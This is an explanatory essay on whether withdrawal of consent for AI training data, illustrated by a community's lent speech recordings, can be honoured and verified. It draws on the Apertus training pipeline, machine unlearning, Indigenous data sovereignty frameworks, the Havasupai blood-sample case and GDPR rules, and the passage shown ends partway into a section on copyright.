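# Can withdrawal of consent for training data be honoured and verified in large models?

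## How training data enters a model and what remains of it

A person or community withdraws consent for training data when they decide that others may no longer use data they gave, or that someone took from them, to build or run an AI model. In a database, honouring that decision means finding the record and deleting it, including from the backups. A trained model, however, consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs, and a given recording is not stored in any particular group of them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, put this first among their reasons for doubting that technical methods can do what lawmakers expect.

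Suppose a community lends an archive 300 hours of recorded speech, with transcripts. A developer gets the collection from the archive and uses it to train a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one small piece after another. Three years later, the community withdraws its consent. (Frameworks for Indigenous data discuss in detail who can make such a decision for a community.) The transcripts make up about 5 million of the 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in the training corpus, which is one part in three million.

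### From the archive to the released model

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of Swiss public research institutions trained a real model of the same size, with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. Its successor also takes in images and sound, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains how speech gets into it. Most developers disclose much less, and many are probably less careful, so Apertus shows what the recordings would go through with a careful developer.

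Developers usually get at least some of their text from datasets that others have assembled, often from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The English web datasets used to train Apertus are all overlapping selections from Common Crawl, so a single page can arrive through several of them. The transcripts could too, because if the archive that holds them ever put them online, a crawler may have copied them years before the developer got in touch.

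The data is then cleaned, and consent already plays a part at this stage. A website's owner can post a file, robots.txt, that lists the crawlers to be kept out. The Apertus team fetched these files as they stood in January 2025 for up to two million of the largest web domains, then removed the text of every site that blocked AI crawlers, including text crawled as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. This withdrawal of consent worked because it came before training. However, only a domain's owner can make it, so the community cannot withdraw its words from the archive's domain this way. The filter also needs the address of the original page. Xu and colleagues report that they could not apply it where a collection had kept only the address of an image host or the name of another dataset.

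The same cleaning replaced e-mail addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. A speaker's name or a family's history matches none of those patterns, so it stays in the text.

Developers then remove duplicates, usually by computing a short fingerprint of each item and keeping one item per fingerprint. The Apertus 1.5 team did this for many of its images but had to switch it off for scanned documents, because different pages with the same layout had the same fingerprint. Removing duplicates can help a later withdrawal because fewer copies reach the model, but it can also hinder one because the remaining copy may not be the archive's. If that copy comes from a blog that reposted a transcript without naming the speaker, nothing in the corpus connects it to the community.

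A tokeniser next cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, 131,072 of them for Apertus, and replaces each with its number. For speech, a codec turns every second of sound into 40 codes drawn from a set of 4,096, so the 300 hours become about 43 million audio tokens, more than eight times the length of the transcripts. Xu and colleagues keep the raw, processed and tokenised data as separate layers and reuse the tokenised layer in later training runs. Deleting the original sound files would therefore leave the other two layers in place, and a codec's decoder can turn the codes back into audible speech. The team also builds two versions of training sequences that alternate between sound and transcript, so that a clip that appears as sound in one version appears as text in the other. After these steps, one recorded sentence may exist in half a dozen files.

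Training begins with pretraining, a very large phase on general data, and continues with fine-tuning, in which smaller stages adapt the model, for instance to follow instructions or transcribe speech. The transcripts could be used in both, and more than once in pretraining, since the Apertus team ran pretraining in five stages and used the same multilingual web data in each. A withdrawal that arrives in the middle of a stage has to wait. In Apertus 1.5, the team fixed the list of datasets before each stage began, because changing it partway would have shifted the sampling plan and silently repeated or skipped other documents.

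The developer may then run the finished model on its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download and keep, as an open-weight model. Others can build derived models from it by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or training a new one on its outputs. Apertus 1.5 is a derived model. Its developers started with the finished weights of the first version, including whatever those weights retained from the training documents. They then trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion.

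Data can also persist outside the model's weights. Many applications search a store of documents when answering a question and add what they find to the model's input. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), lists these retrieval stores along with the indexes built over them, caches, the long-term memories of AI agents and records of past interactions. A developer could retrain the model without the transcripts and still serve them to users from any of these. For the lent recordings, one would look in the following places.

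| Place | What is there | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Archive and its backups | The original sound and transcripts | The archive |
| Developer's datasets | Raw, processed and tokenised files | The developer |
| Copies of those datasets elsewhere | The same files, perhaps under another name | Each holder, if anyone knows who they are |
| Checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) | Weights, often with running averages of past adjustments | The developer, and anyone who downloaded a published one |
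| Final weights | Small changes to nearly every number | The developer, and every holder of a downloaded copy |
| Derived models | Changes inherited from the parent model | Whoever made or holds each model |
| Retrieval stores, indexes and caches | Passages, or numerical summaries of them | Whoever runs the application |
| Logs and agent memories | Passages that users pasted in or the model produced | Whoever runs the application |

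Checkpoints are easy to overlook. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps, so that they would lose little work if hardware failed, and published some of them. Only checkpoints saved before the first step that used the transcripts are unaffected by them.

### What a training step does to the weights

In each step the model receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did: for each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form,

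$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(x_i;\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\ell(x_i;\theta_t)$ is the loss on the $i$-th of the $B$ sequences in the batch.

The averaging merges each item's effect on a weight with the effects of other items. Suppose a passage from the transcripts would raise one weight by 3 units and a page of tax advice would lower it by 2. The weight rises by the average, half a unit, and nobody can work out the 3 from that half unit.

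At the scale of Apertus, the other training data far outweighs the community's transcripts. In the later part of pretraining, a batch held 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The transcripts would fill about 1,200 sequences. Scattered at random over the run's 1.1 million steps and used once, they would appear in roughly one step in 900, generally as a single sequence among two to four thousand unrelated ones. Each transcript would make a minute change to almost all of the model's 70 billion parameters, because in a model of this design every token passes through all the layers. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers claim to find where particular facts are stored in a model, but finding a fact is still some way from isolating what one speaker's recording contributed to it.

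Real training mixes the data more than the formula suggests. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose one with an unusually long memory, so a transcript's gradient continues to affect later steps, though less each time. They also capped the overall size of the gradient, and the cap took effect at almost every step. When it does, it shrinks the whole batch's gradient by a single factor that depends on every sequence in the batch, so the size of the transcript's contribution depended partly on the other sequences.

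Once a transcript has changed a model's weights, the training program computes every later gradient from the changed weights, so what the model learns from everyone else's later text is slightly different too. Even a developer who had logged each transcript's own contribution could not undo its influence by subtracting that contribution at the end, because its effects on later updates would remain. The only general way to find out what the model would have learned without the transcript is to run the training again without it.

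### Memorisation and generalisation

Training can leave both memorised passages and general patterns in a model's weights. A model has memorised a passage if someone can get it to reproduce the passage exactly or almost exactly. It has generalised if it has learned a pattern from many sources, such as how a language forms its past tense. According to Bogen and colleagues, most of what a useful model learns is generalisation, though models also retain some training data almost exactly.

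The Apertus team tested for memorisation by inserting passages from old books into the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the model with the opening of a passage and scored the overlap between its next 500 tokens and the original from 0 to 1. Even after 128 exposures, the scores stayed near 0.18, the level for passages that were not in the training data. However, the team had left about 2% of tokens out of the training loss as a precaution. A calculation on the 50 preceding tokens determined which ones, so identical copies of a passage always had the same gaps and the model was never trained to predict the passage in full. A model trained without such a measure may well reproduce more of its training text.

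The method failed on 22 of 10,672 planted passages, which the model reproduced with an overlap of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web in versions with different line breaks. A different line break changes which words are left out, so one copy supplies words that another omits. A story that many people have posted in slightly different forms is therefore at much greater risk of being reproduced than a transcript that occurs once. High overlap can also occur without memorisation. The model scored well on tables and lists of contents because it had learned the template, and a prayer with a recurring refrain might score well for the same reason.

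A clean result on this test would show the community only that the model does not recite the transcripts under those prompts. The other 98% of their tokens still changed the weights, and the model may use what it learned from them to produce information that no transcript contains. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information, as opposed to the observed information in the training data. In their example, one text says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document states it.

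The figure of one part in three million is misleading here because it is the transcripts' share of the whole corpus. Apertus trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, and many of these have very little text available. If the community's language is one of them, 5 million tokens could be most of the model's training data in that language, and its ability to produce a sentence in it could depend largely on the lent recordings. The rest of that ability might come from a missionary's grammar and a radio station's website, and the effects of all these sources are mixed in the same weights.

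### Forget set, retain set and machine unlearning

Computer scientists call the training data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Machine unlearning is any method meant to make a trained model behave as if its training had never included the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as bringing the altered model's outputs as close as possible to those of a retrained reference model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. How close the outputs must be, and whether outputs are the right thing to compare, depend on what one means by removal.

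The definition assumes that someone can list the contents of the forget set. In the invented case, these should presumably include not only the 5 million tokens of transcript and 43 million of sound, but also reposted copies, any translations, and any practice questions that the developer generated from the transcripts for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed, and that some requests concern facts whose source records nobody knows. Making the list requires a provenance record of whom the data came from, on what terms, and which training runs used it. The developers of Apertus publish the versions and licences of its datasets, so they could at least begin. A developer that kept only the tokenised files would have to search 15 trillion tokens for the voices of people whose names it never recorded.

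## What Indigenous and community data frameworks ask for

Someone has to settle who may withdraw those voices, and what the developer then owes, before anyone searches a corpus for them. Indigenous peoples have argued over both matters with researchers, archives and governments for decades. They claim a right to govern data from and about them, their lands and their cultures, which they call Indigenous data sovereignty. Most of the texts their organisations have written on this right came out of disputes over health surveys, censuses and research collections, so much of what people now read into them about AI models is inference.

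The lent recordings fall well within the scope of these frameworks. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, count oral histories, stories and clan knowledge as Indigenous data, along with information about lands and administrative records about individuals. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The Fundamentals of OCAP®*, an online course from a Canadian non-profit, adds languages, songs and ceremonies.

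### Where the frameworks come from

The oldest of these frameworks, OCAP, dates from 1998, when the committee steering a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada formulated the principles of ownership, control, access and possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, explains that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control can cover a research project from start to finish. Access means that First Nations can obtain information about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else has access to it. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre treats as the way to protect ownership. The principles responded to complaints that outsiders had studied First Nations to exhaustion and often never brought the results back.

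The OCAP principles belong to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general, and each community may interpret them in its own way. The Centre registered OCAP as a trademark after it found that academics and others were distorting it. Citing OCAP for demands it does not contain would risk distorting it again. Regional bodies have published their own explanations, including the Alberta First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession* (2014).

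In *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network in Aotearoa New Zealand, starts from an inherent Māori right to control Māori data, including its reuse. It wants free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to underpin the collection and use of all data from or about Māori. Under this standard from Indigenous rights law, a people must agree without pressure, beforehand and with full information. Where consent is less clear, the network wants stronger governance to compensate.

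Also in 2018, participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, set out to draft principles that would apply worldwide. Carroll and colleagues list nine existing documents that informed the workshop. The participants saw that the mainstream documents focused on the qualities of data, while the Indigenous ones put more weight on people and purposes. They drafted what became the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It complements FAIR, a set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The drafters of CARE wanted Indigenous peoples to share in that reuse on their own terms, so they had little reason to write a clause about deletion.

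The newer texts come closer to addressing AI. *Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules for New Zealand's public service. Its publisher, Te Kāhui Raraunga, is the working arm of a group of iwi (tribal) leaders, and it added a framework for AI in October 2025 (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). The Global Indigenous Data Alliance returned to CARE in a 2025 communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*. In December 2025, Canadian chiefs meeting in Ottawa adopted by consensus the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The most direct text is a short paper of June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, by the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine. The Council is a public body in British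 Columbia that supports First Nations languages, and Pine works at Canada's National Research Council.

### What they wrote and what readers infer

| Text | In writing | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP | Community control of information and physical possession of it; in the Alberta centre's account, control up to the destruction of data, and repatriation | Any claim on a trained model |
| Te Mana Raraunga, 2018 | Control of use and reuse; Māori decide which data is open and which restricted | That Māori may restrict data they once left open, and what then happens to models trained on it |
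| CARE, 2019 | Collective and individual FPIC for collection and use; records of provenance, purpose and limits of consent | Withdrawal, deletion, return, models |
| Māori Data Governance Model, 2023 | Consent as a continuing negotiation; return of unused data; deletion of agencies' copies after full repatriation; a right to know whether data trains algorithms | A general right to withdraw; removal from trained systems; duties of private companies |
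| Māori AI framework, 2025, as RNZ reported it | Ability to exit or change systems that turn out prejudiced; public register of algorithms; independent monitor | That people who exit can take their data out |
| Global Indigenous Data Alliance communiqué, 2025 | CARE applies to data already collected | That communities may now refuse uses that began earlier |
| Assembly of First Nations, 2025 | First Nations control what data they share and who may access data products | That a model is a data product |
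| First Peoples' Cultural Council and co-authors, 2026 | Continued consent, also before deployment and distribution; community ownership of data and models | What a developer must do when consent ends |

None of these frameworks covers machine unlearning. The closest to a deletion clause is the passage on repatriation by Kukutai and colleagues. Under full repatriation, an agency hands all Māori data back to a repository that Māori control and deletes its own copies and backups. It may keep a copy for a purpose such as disaster recovery if Māori agree, but it must request temporary access to use the data later. Kukutai and colleagues also describe partial repatriation, in which the community receives digital copies and the agency keeps its own, and they insist that such sharing must not become the endpoint. A developer could easily offer the lending community this second arrangement, giving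 it a copy of the 300 hours of speech and calling that a return while continuing to train on the data.

Even full repatriation covers only files, not a model's weights. An argument for extending it to weights could start from what Kukutai and colleagues write about anonymised records, which is that data from Māori people or places remains Māori data after names and tribal affiliations are removed. One might likewise argue that turning recordings into weights does not change whose they are. This reasoning goes too far for a general model, because the weights would then belong to every people whose text is in the corpus. It is much stronger for a speech model fine-tuned on one community's recordings and little else.

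The June 2026 paper also applies most naturally to that second kind of model. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors tell companies that community collaborators must own data and models entirely and decide how anyone uses or distributes synthesised speech. The paper also calls for access only by permission and no open release without clear consent from a community language authority. A company can meet all these terms when it builds a speech synthesiser with one First Nation, but it could not give each of 1,800 language communities entire ownership of the same general-purpose model, and the paper has no rule for dividing that ownership.

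As RNZ reported it, the exit provision in the Māori AI framework concerns the ability to leave or change a system when prejudice or stereotyping emerges. That may not cover a community that objects to a fair model because nobody asked before training it. Leaving a system is also different from removing one's recordings from it.

Readers may also interpret CARE's provision on evidence too broadly. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance calls for meaningful and openly available evidence of efforts to support self-determination and of the benefits that Indigenous peoples receive, which stops short of proof of deletion. Its request for metadata on the provenance of data and the limits of consent is more relevant to withdrawal, because a developer cannot remove data it cannot find. Kukutai and colleagues go into more detail, asking for public flags that show which uses people have agreed to, and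 for each data set's flags to be kept when an agency merges it with others. The Apertus team found that web corpora are far from meeting this standard.

### Taking back consent

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, requires free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) in several articles but has no rule for withdrawing it. Under Article 11, states owe redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without FPIC.

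UN bodies have filled the gap in different ways. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in its 2016 manual on FPIC, tells project staff that a people that has consented can withdraw at any stage. The 2013 guidelines of the UN-REDD Programme, which works on forest conservation, describe consent as a yes, a no or a yes with conditions, which a people can reconsider if the planned activities change or relevant new information emerges. The FAO's rule requires no reason for withdrawing, but under the UN-REDD wording a people would need to point to a change or new information, which a developer could dispute.

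The FAO wrote its manual with farming and forestry projects in mind, but its position matters for data because both Māori texts cite the manual. Te Mana Raraunga refers to it in the footnote to its consent principle, and Kukutai and colleagues quote its definition of FPIC. Neither text repeats the manual's sentence on withdrawal. Kukutai and colleagues do call consent an ongoing, negotiated process that evolves as the use of the data and wider society change. They also ask whether grown children can revoke consent their parents gave for them, but they don't answer the question.

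Other writers emphasise that consent should be ongoing. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors ask for "free, prior, informed and continued consent" for as long as a project lasts. In an opinion piece for *UN Chronicle*, United Nations University researchers Miole and Park (2026) call for consent in the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of AI systems. If consent has to continue, people can presumably withdraw it, since otherwise "continued" would add nothing to "prior". But neither text explains what a developer has to do if they withdraw it.

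How far back a withdrawal reaches is harder to settle. FPIC took shape around projects such as mines and dams. A people that withdraws consent after a dam is built can refuse further works, but the valley is already flooded. A developer will want to treat training the same way, as a use that ended with the training run, so that withdrawal only keeps the recordings out of the next run. The community can answer that the use continues, because the model draws on the recordings whenever it produces a sentence in the community's language.

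The June 2026 paper partly supports the community. The Council and its co-authors require consent before anyone deploys or distributes a model, its training data or its synthesised speech. Consent to training therefore does not cover deployment or distribution, and a withdrawal that arrives a week before release should stop the release. The paper is less helpful after release because its standard applies for the duration of a project, and an open-weight model outlasts the project that made it.

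"Withdrawal" implies earlier consent, but for many recordings nobody consented to AI training. A speaker recorded by a linguist in 1985 could not have agreed to the training of a language model. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the lead technician of Te Kāhui Raraunga, told RNZ that people had provided data "but not really with the permission" for its use in AI. A community in this position is refusing a use that nobody asked it about. It could rely on the UN-REDD wording instead of the FAO's broad rule, since training an AI model is surely a change of activity.

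The Global Indigenous Data Alliance communiqué supports the same conclusion. If CARE applies to data that institutions collected long ago, then so does its requirement of FPIC, and a developer would have to ask now about recordings it already holds. Asking only makes sense if the developer would accept a refusal. This is a one-step inference, and it covers data taken from people as well as data they gave.

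### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon in Arizona, withdrew their blood samples from research, and this went about as well as a withdrawal can because they could physically take the samples home. From 1990 onwards, members worried about diabetes in the tribe gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. The consent form described the research broadly, as a study of the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, but donors understood that it was about diabetes. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research placed the tribe's distant ancestors in Asia, whereas the Havasupai hold that they originated in the canyon.

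Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the wider uses in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's employees from its land, and lawsuits followed. The geneticist who had led the laboratory work maintained that the donors had consented to it. No court decided whether she was right, because the university's governing board settled in April 2010. It apologised, paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood. The First Nations Information Governance Centre names the diabetes study among the abuses that motivated OCAP, but the committee in Canada coined that term five years before the tribe learned of the wider uses.

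The settlement could not undo the research. Papers based on the blood stayed in journals and libraries, as did the conclusions other scientists had drawn from them. Researchers elsewhere had worked with some of the samples, and any measurements they had made were stored as data, which could not be handed back the way blood samples could. The findings about inbreeding and schizophrenia also affected members who had never given blood.

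The lent tapes correspond to the vials. What the model learned from them is more like the published findings, since it has mixed with other knowledge and no longer depends on the original. The lending community has one advantage, because a developer can take a model that runs on its own servers out of service, while a journal cannot make its readers forget an article. But the community would be able to check less for itself. The Havasupai could look into the freezer and see that it was empty, although they had to trust other laboratories about theirs. The lending community would have to trust the developer about nearly everything.

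### Who decides for a community

The harm to members who gave no blood is the best argument for collective consent. Kukutai and colleagues apply this argument to genealogies and genetic data, which are both personal and collective, so one person's agreement cannot cover risks to the whole group. But someone has to exercise a collective right, and the frameworks give the least guidance on what to do when people within or between communities disagree.

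Suppose the council of the lending community withdraws all 300 hours, but a storyteller who recorded six of them wants hers to stay. CARE gives both the collective and the individual a right to FPIC and does not rank them. Te Mana Raraunga holds that collective rights will prevail over individual ones in some contexts, but does not list them. If both consents are necessary, either party can take the six hours out. One reason to favour removal is that the storyteller can record her stories again for whomever she likes, while the community may never get them out of a released model. But the council may represent only one faction, and young people who practise the language with a speech app may lose the app through a decision they had no part in.

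Lenders that apply FPIC to mines and dams do not require unanimity. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, accepts in its standard on Indigenous peoples that a community can consent even if some of its members openly disagree. Presumably a community can also withdraw consent despite such disagreement. The developer is in no position to judge the dispute, but it has to know whose request to act on. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors want communities to ask companies how they verify that the speakers they work with have the mandate to share what belongs to the community. It would be odd not to check the mandate of those who withdraw consent as well.

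In an old collection, many of the speakers will have died. Kukutai and colleagues ask, but do not answer, who then decides whether the consent still applies and how the family and the agency should renegotiate it. Families and communities may have different things at stake, since the stories may belong to the whole community but the voice was that of one family's grandmother. The Council and its co-authors report that communities fear AI tools that impersonate members, especially those who have died. A family could reasonably accept a model that transcribes speech but refuse one that talks in their grandmother's voice. If the developer makes them accept or refuse both together, they will probably refuse. Kukutai and colleagues warn about bundled consent, in which people have to agree to several uses at once, and withdrawal can be bundled in the same way.

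Consent forms cannot resolve a conflict between two communities that speak the same language. If both have lent recordings to a developer, one may withdraw while the other is happy with the model. The developer may then remove all of the first community's recordings and still have a model that speaks the language, because it was also trained on the second's. None of the frameworks gives one community a veto over what another does with its own recordings. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance asks institutions to put local rules before CARE, but this does not settle which community's rules should prevail when they conflict. Kukutai and colleagues want agencies to have the explicit support of at least one collective rights-holder before they collect new Māori data. By the same reasoning, one community's support might be enough to continue using a model, though a community that has just withdrawn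 is unlikely to agree.

The sensible course is to define the forget set by who supplied the recordings rather than by their language. The first community can withdraw recordings supplied by its own people. Withdrawing the language itself, or joint recordings such as a conversation between speakers from both places, would require both communities to agree.

The frameworks differ most from ordinary practice on material that is legally public. A web crawler's operator tends to treat a public page as available. Te Mana Raraunga holds that Māori decide which Māori data is open, and the Council and its co-authors ask companies how they get consent from the community as well as from the copyright holder, even for "public domain" material. For example, a missionary or linguist may have published a ceremony that the community never agreed to share, and the text then entered the public domain with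 time, without anyone's consent. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, attaches its own Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence to language data for related reasons.

The difficulty is that the definitions are broad. Carroll and colleagues include data that governments and other institutions generate about Indigenous peoples and their territories. Under that definition, a newspaper report on a tribal council's budget is Indigenous data too. If a community could withdraw everything about itself, its leaders could remove criticism, including criticism by its own members. The drafters wrote about governance and benefit, and nothing suggests that they had this in mind. Still, a workable right of withdrawal must cover less than all Indigenous data. A community's claim is strongest for recordings it made or lent, nearly as strong for a ceremony that an outsider published against its wishes, and very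 weak for ordinary reporting.

Some material should never have reached a developer. Miole and Park write that communities should be able to share some knowledge only under their own protocols and leave some undigitised. For a secret song, withdrawing consent later is a poor substitute for refusing at the start, and it may even do harm, because the developer could use a detailed request to identify the sensitive material among its 15 trillion tokens.

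### Five demands

A community that withdraws its consent can base five demands on these texts, some stated outright and others inferred. It need not make all five, because the frameworks aim at benefit as much as protection. A community that wants speech tools for its children, for example, may prefer owning a model to having the influence of its data removed from one.

1. Stop further use. The developer keeps the recordings and transcripts out of every new training run, takes them out of the document stores that its applications search, and passes them to nobody else. This follows from any reading of FPIC on which a people can withdraw at all. Whether running an already trained model counts as further use remains in dispute.

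2. Return or delete copies. The developer gives the community whatever it lacks and then deletes its own raw, processed and tokenised files, including backups. Kukutai and colleagues state this duty for public agencies, and the Alberta centre includes the destruction of data in what First Nations control. The order matters: for an endangered language, a careless deletion could destroy the only good copy.

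3. Remove the influence from models. The developer changes or replaces its models so that they behave as if it had never trained them on the recordings. No framework contains this demand. Its supporters infer it from the right to control use and reuse, and from Te Mana Raraunga's aim of protecting future generations from harm.

4. Control derived models. The community decides whether anyone may deploy, release, fine-tune or sell a model made with its recordings, and whether a machine may speak in its members' voices. The Council and its co-authors demand outright ownership where companies work with a community. The Assembly of First Nations affirms control over who may access data products, which may or may not include models.

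5. Receive evidence. The community learns which models its recordings trained and can check what the developer did about each of the other demands. Kukutai and colleagues put the first half in writing, as a right to know whether Māori data trains algorithms. The public register and independent monitor in the Māori AI framework would help with the second half, but no text sets out what would prove that a recording's influence is gone.

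## What laws and licences let people demand

The law gives fairly good support to the first two demands, stopping further use and deleting copies, but supports the other three only in special cases. The legal claim nearly always belongs to someone other than the community. Data protection law protects living individuals, copyright belongs to whoever wrote or recorded the material, regulators choose their own cases, and a licence mainly binds those who accepted it.

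| Demand | Best legal route | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further use | Data protection law; copyright; a contract or licence | Each living speaker; the copyright holder; whoever granted permission |
| Return or delete copies | Data protection law for deletion; the loan agreement for return | Each living speaker; the lender, against the archive |
| Remove the influence from models | An order to retrain or delete a model | A regulator |
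| Control derived models | A contract or licence; copyright, if weights contain a copy | Whoever granted permission; the copyright holder |
| Receive evidence | A developer's duty to show that it complies | Mostly the regulator |

### Withdrawal and erasure under the GDPR

Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If someone validly consented to training, the training run stays lawful, and the developer's obligations start on the day she withdraws.

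Article 17 adds a right to erasure. A speaker can demand deletion if she has withdrawn her consent and the developer has no other legal ground for keeping the data, if she has successfully objected to its use, or if the developer processed it unlawfully. The exceptions include one for archiving and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, which a public archive or university laboratory might well invoke. The right covers the sound files, transcripts and tokenised copies, but it covers the weights only if they contain her personal data.

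Often there is no consent to withdraw, because the GDPR also allows a developer to process personal data for its "legitimate interests" without asking anyone, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the developer's. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this ground in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. A speaker whose recordings are used on this ground has to object under Article 21, giving reasons that relate to her own situation, and the developer can refuse if it has compelling grounds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI, and to add an unconditional right to object. The speaker would then not have to give reasons, but she would still have to find out that her voice was in the corpus.

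The GDPR protects identifiable living people and gives a community no rights of its own, so the council in the invented case could not withdraw the 300 hours. Each speaker could withdraw her own part, and the storyteller who wants her six hours to stay would not need to do anything. A non-profit organisation can bring complaints for people who authorise it to, which would help in practice. The regulation also covers living people whom a storyteller mentions, so someone who was never recorded may have a claim. It does not cover speakers who have died, though EU countries may make their own rules for them.

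A developer established in the EU has to comply with the GDPR wherever the speakers live. One based elsewhere has to comply mainly when it offers services to people in the EU or monitors what they do there. A First Nation's members in British Columbia could therefore have GDPR rights against a laboratory in Paris but not against one in California.

### When a model counts as anonymous

National data protection authorities, which coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), decide whether a model's weights contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says they must judge each model separately, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. This rules out treating every trained model as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, as some developers would like to do.

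A model counts as anonymous if there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must supply evidence of anonymity, not merely assert it.

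Some models fail this test by design, such as the Board's example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. A living speaker would therefore have a strong case against a synthetic version of her voice, but a family would not if the voice were that of their dead grandmother.

If a general model trained on the transcripts recites none of them and reveals nothing about the speakers, its developer has a good argument that it is anonymous. Anonymity would not answer the community's objection, though, because the model could still tell a clan's story in the clan's own language. A story or a language is personal data only if it relates to an identifiable person.

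The Irish authority had asked the Board about training that was unlawful from the start, so the opinion does not directly address a speaker who gives valid consent and later withdraws it. If the model is not anonymous, her position after she withdraws is probably similar, because storing and running the model counts as processing personal data, which then needs a legal ground other than her consent.

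An authority can respond to unlawful training by fining the developer, temporarily restricting the processing or ordering the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. Where that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists include the gravity of the infringement, the risk to the people concerned, the volume of their data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and alternatives such as retraining. These factors favour the developers of very large models. An authority seems unlikely to order the deletion of a model with 70 billion weights over one part in three million of its corpus. A small speech recogniser trained mostly on the lent recordings would be much more likely to face such an order.

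The Board also says that a second company deploying the model should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. But if the developer can show that it made the model anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of its later use. Authorities can still act against the training itself.

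Legitimate interests may be a weaker defence for these recordings than for most web text. Data that reveals ethnic origin, religious beliefs or health needs a further justification under Article 9, and recordings of an Indigenous community are likely to reveal all three. The opinion does not cover this category of data, but it cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that ruling, if the sensitive items cannot be separated from the rest at the time of collection, even one of them makes it unlawful to process the whole set unless an exception applies. Taken literally, this would make almost any web corpus unlawful, and authorities have not applied it that way. A speaker with a specific complaint about a specific recording could still make good use of the ruling.

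Some of the Board's suggestions go further than the law requires. A developer can strengthen its case for legitimate interests by waiting a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, offering an unconditional opt-out, or erasing data even where Article 17 does not oblige it to. It can also let people report passages the model has memorised, then try to remove those passages with unlearning techniques. The waiting period would probably help the lending community most, since it comes before training, but only if someone tells the community it has begun.

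### Whether weights contain a copy

Copyright claims also depend on whether a model's weights contain a copy of the work. If they contain a copy of a song, everyone who hosts or distributes the model is copying the song, and the copyright owner can try to stop them. Otherwise, the owner can object only to the copying done during training, perhaps years ago in another country, and to any outputs that reproduce the song. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contain copies, within a week of each other.

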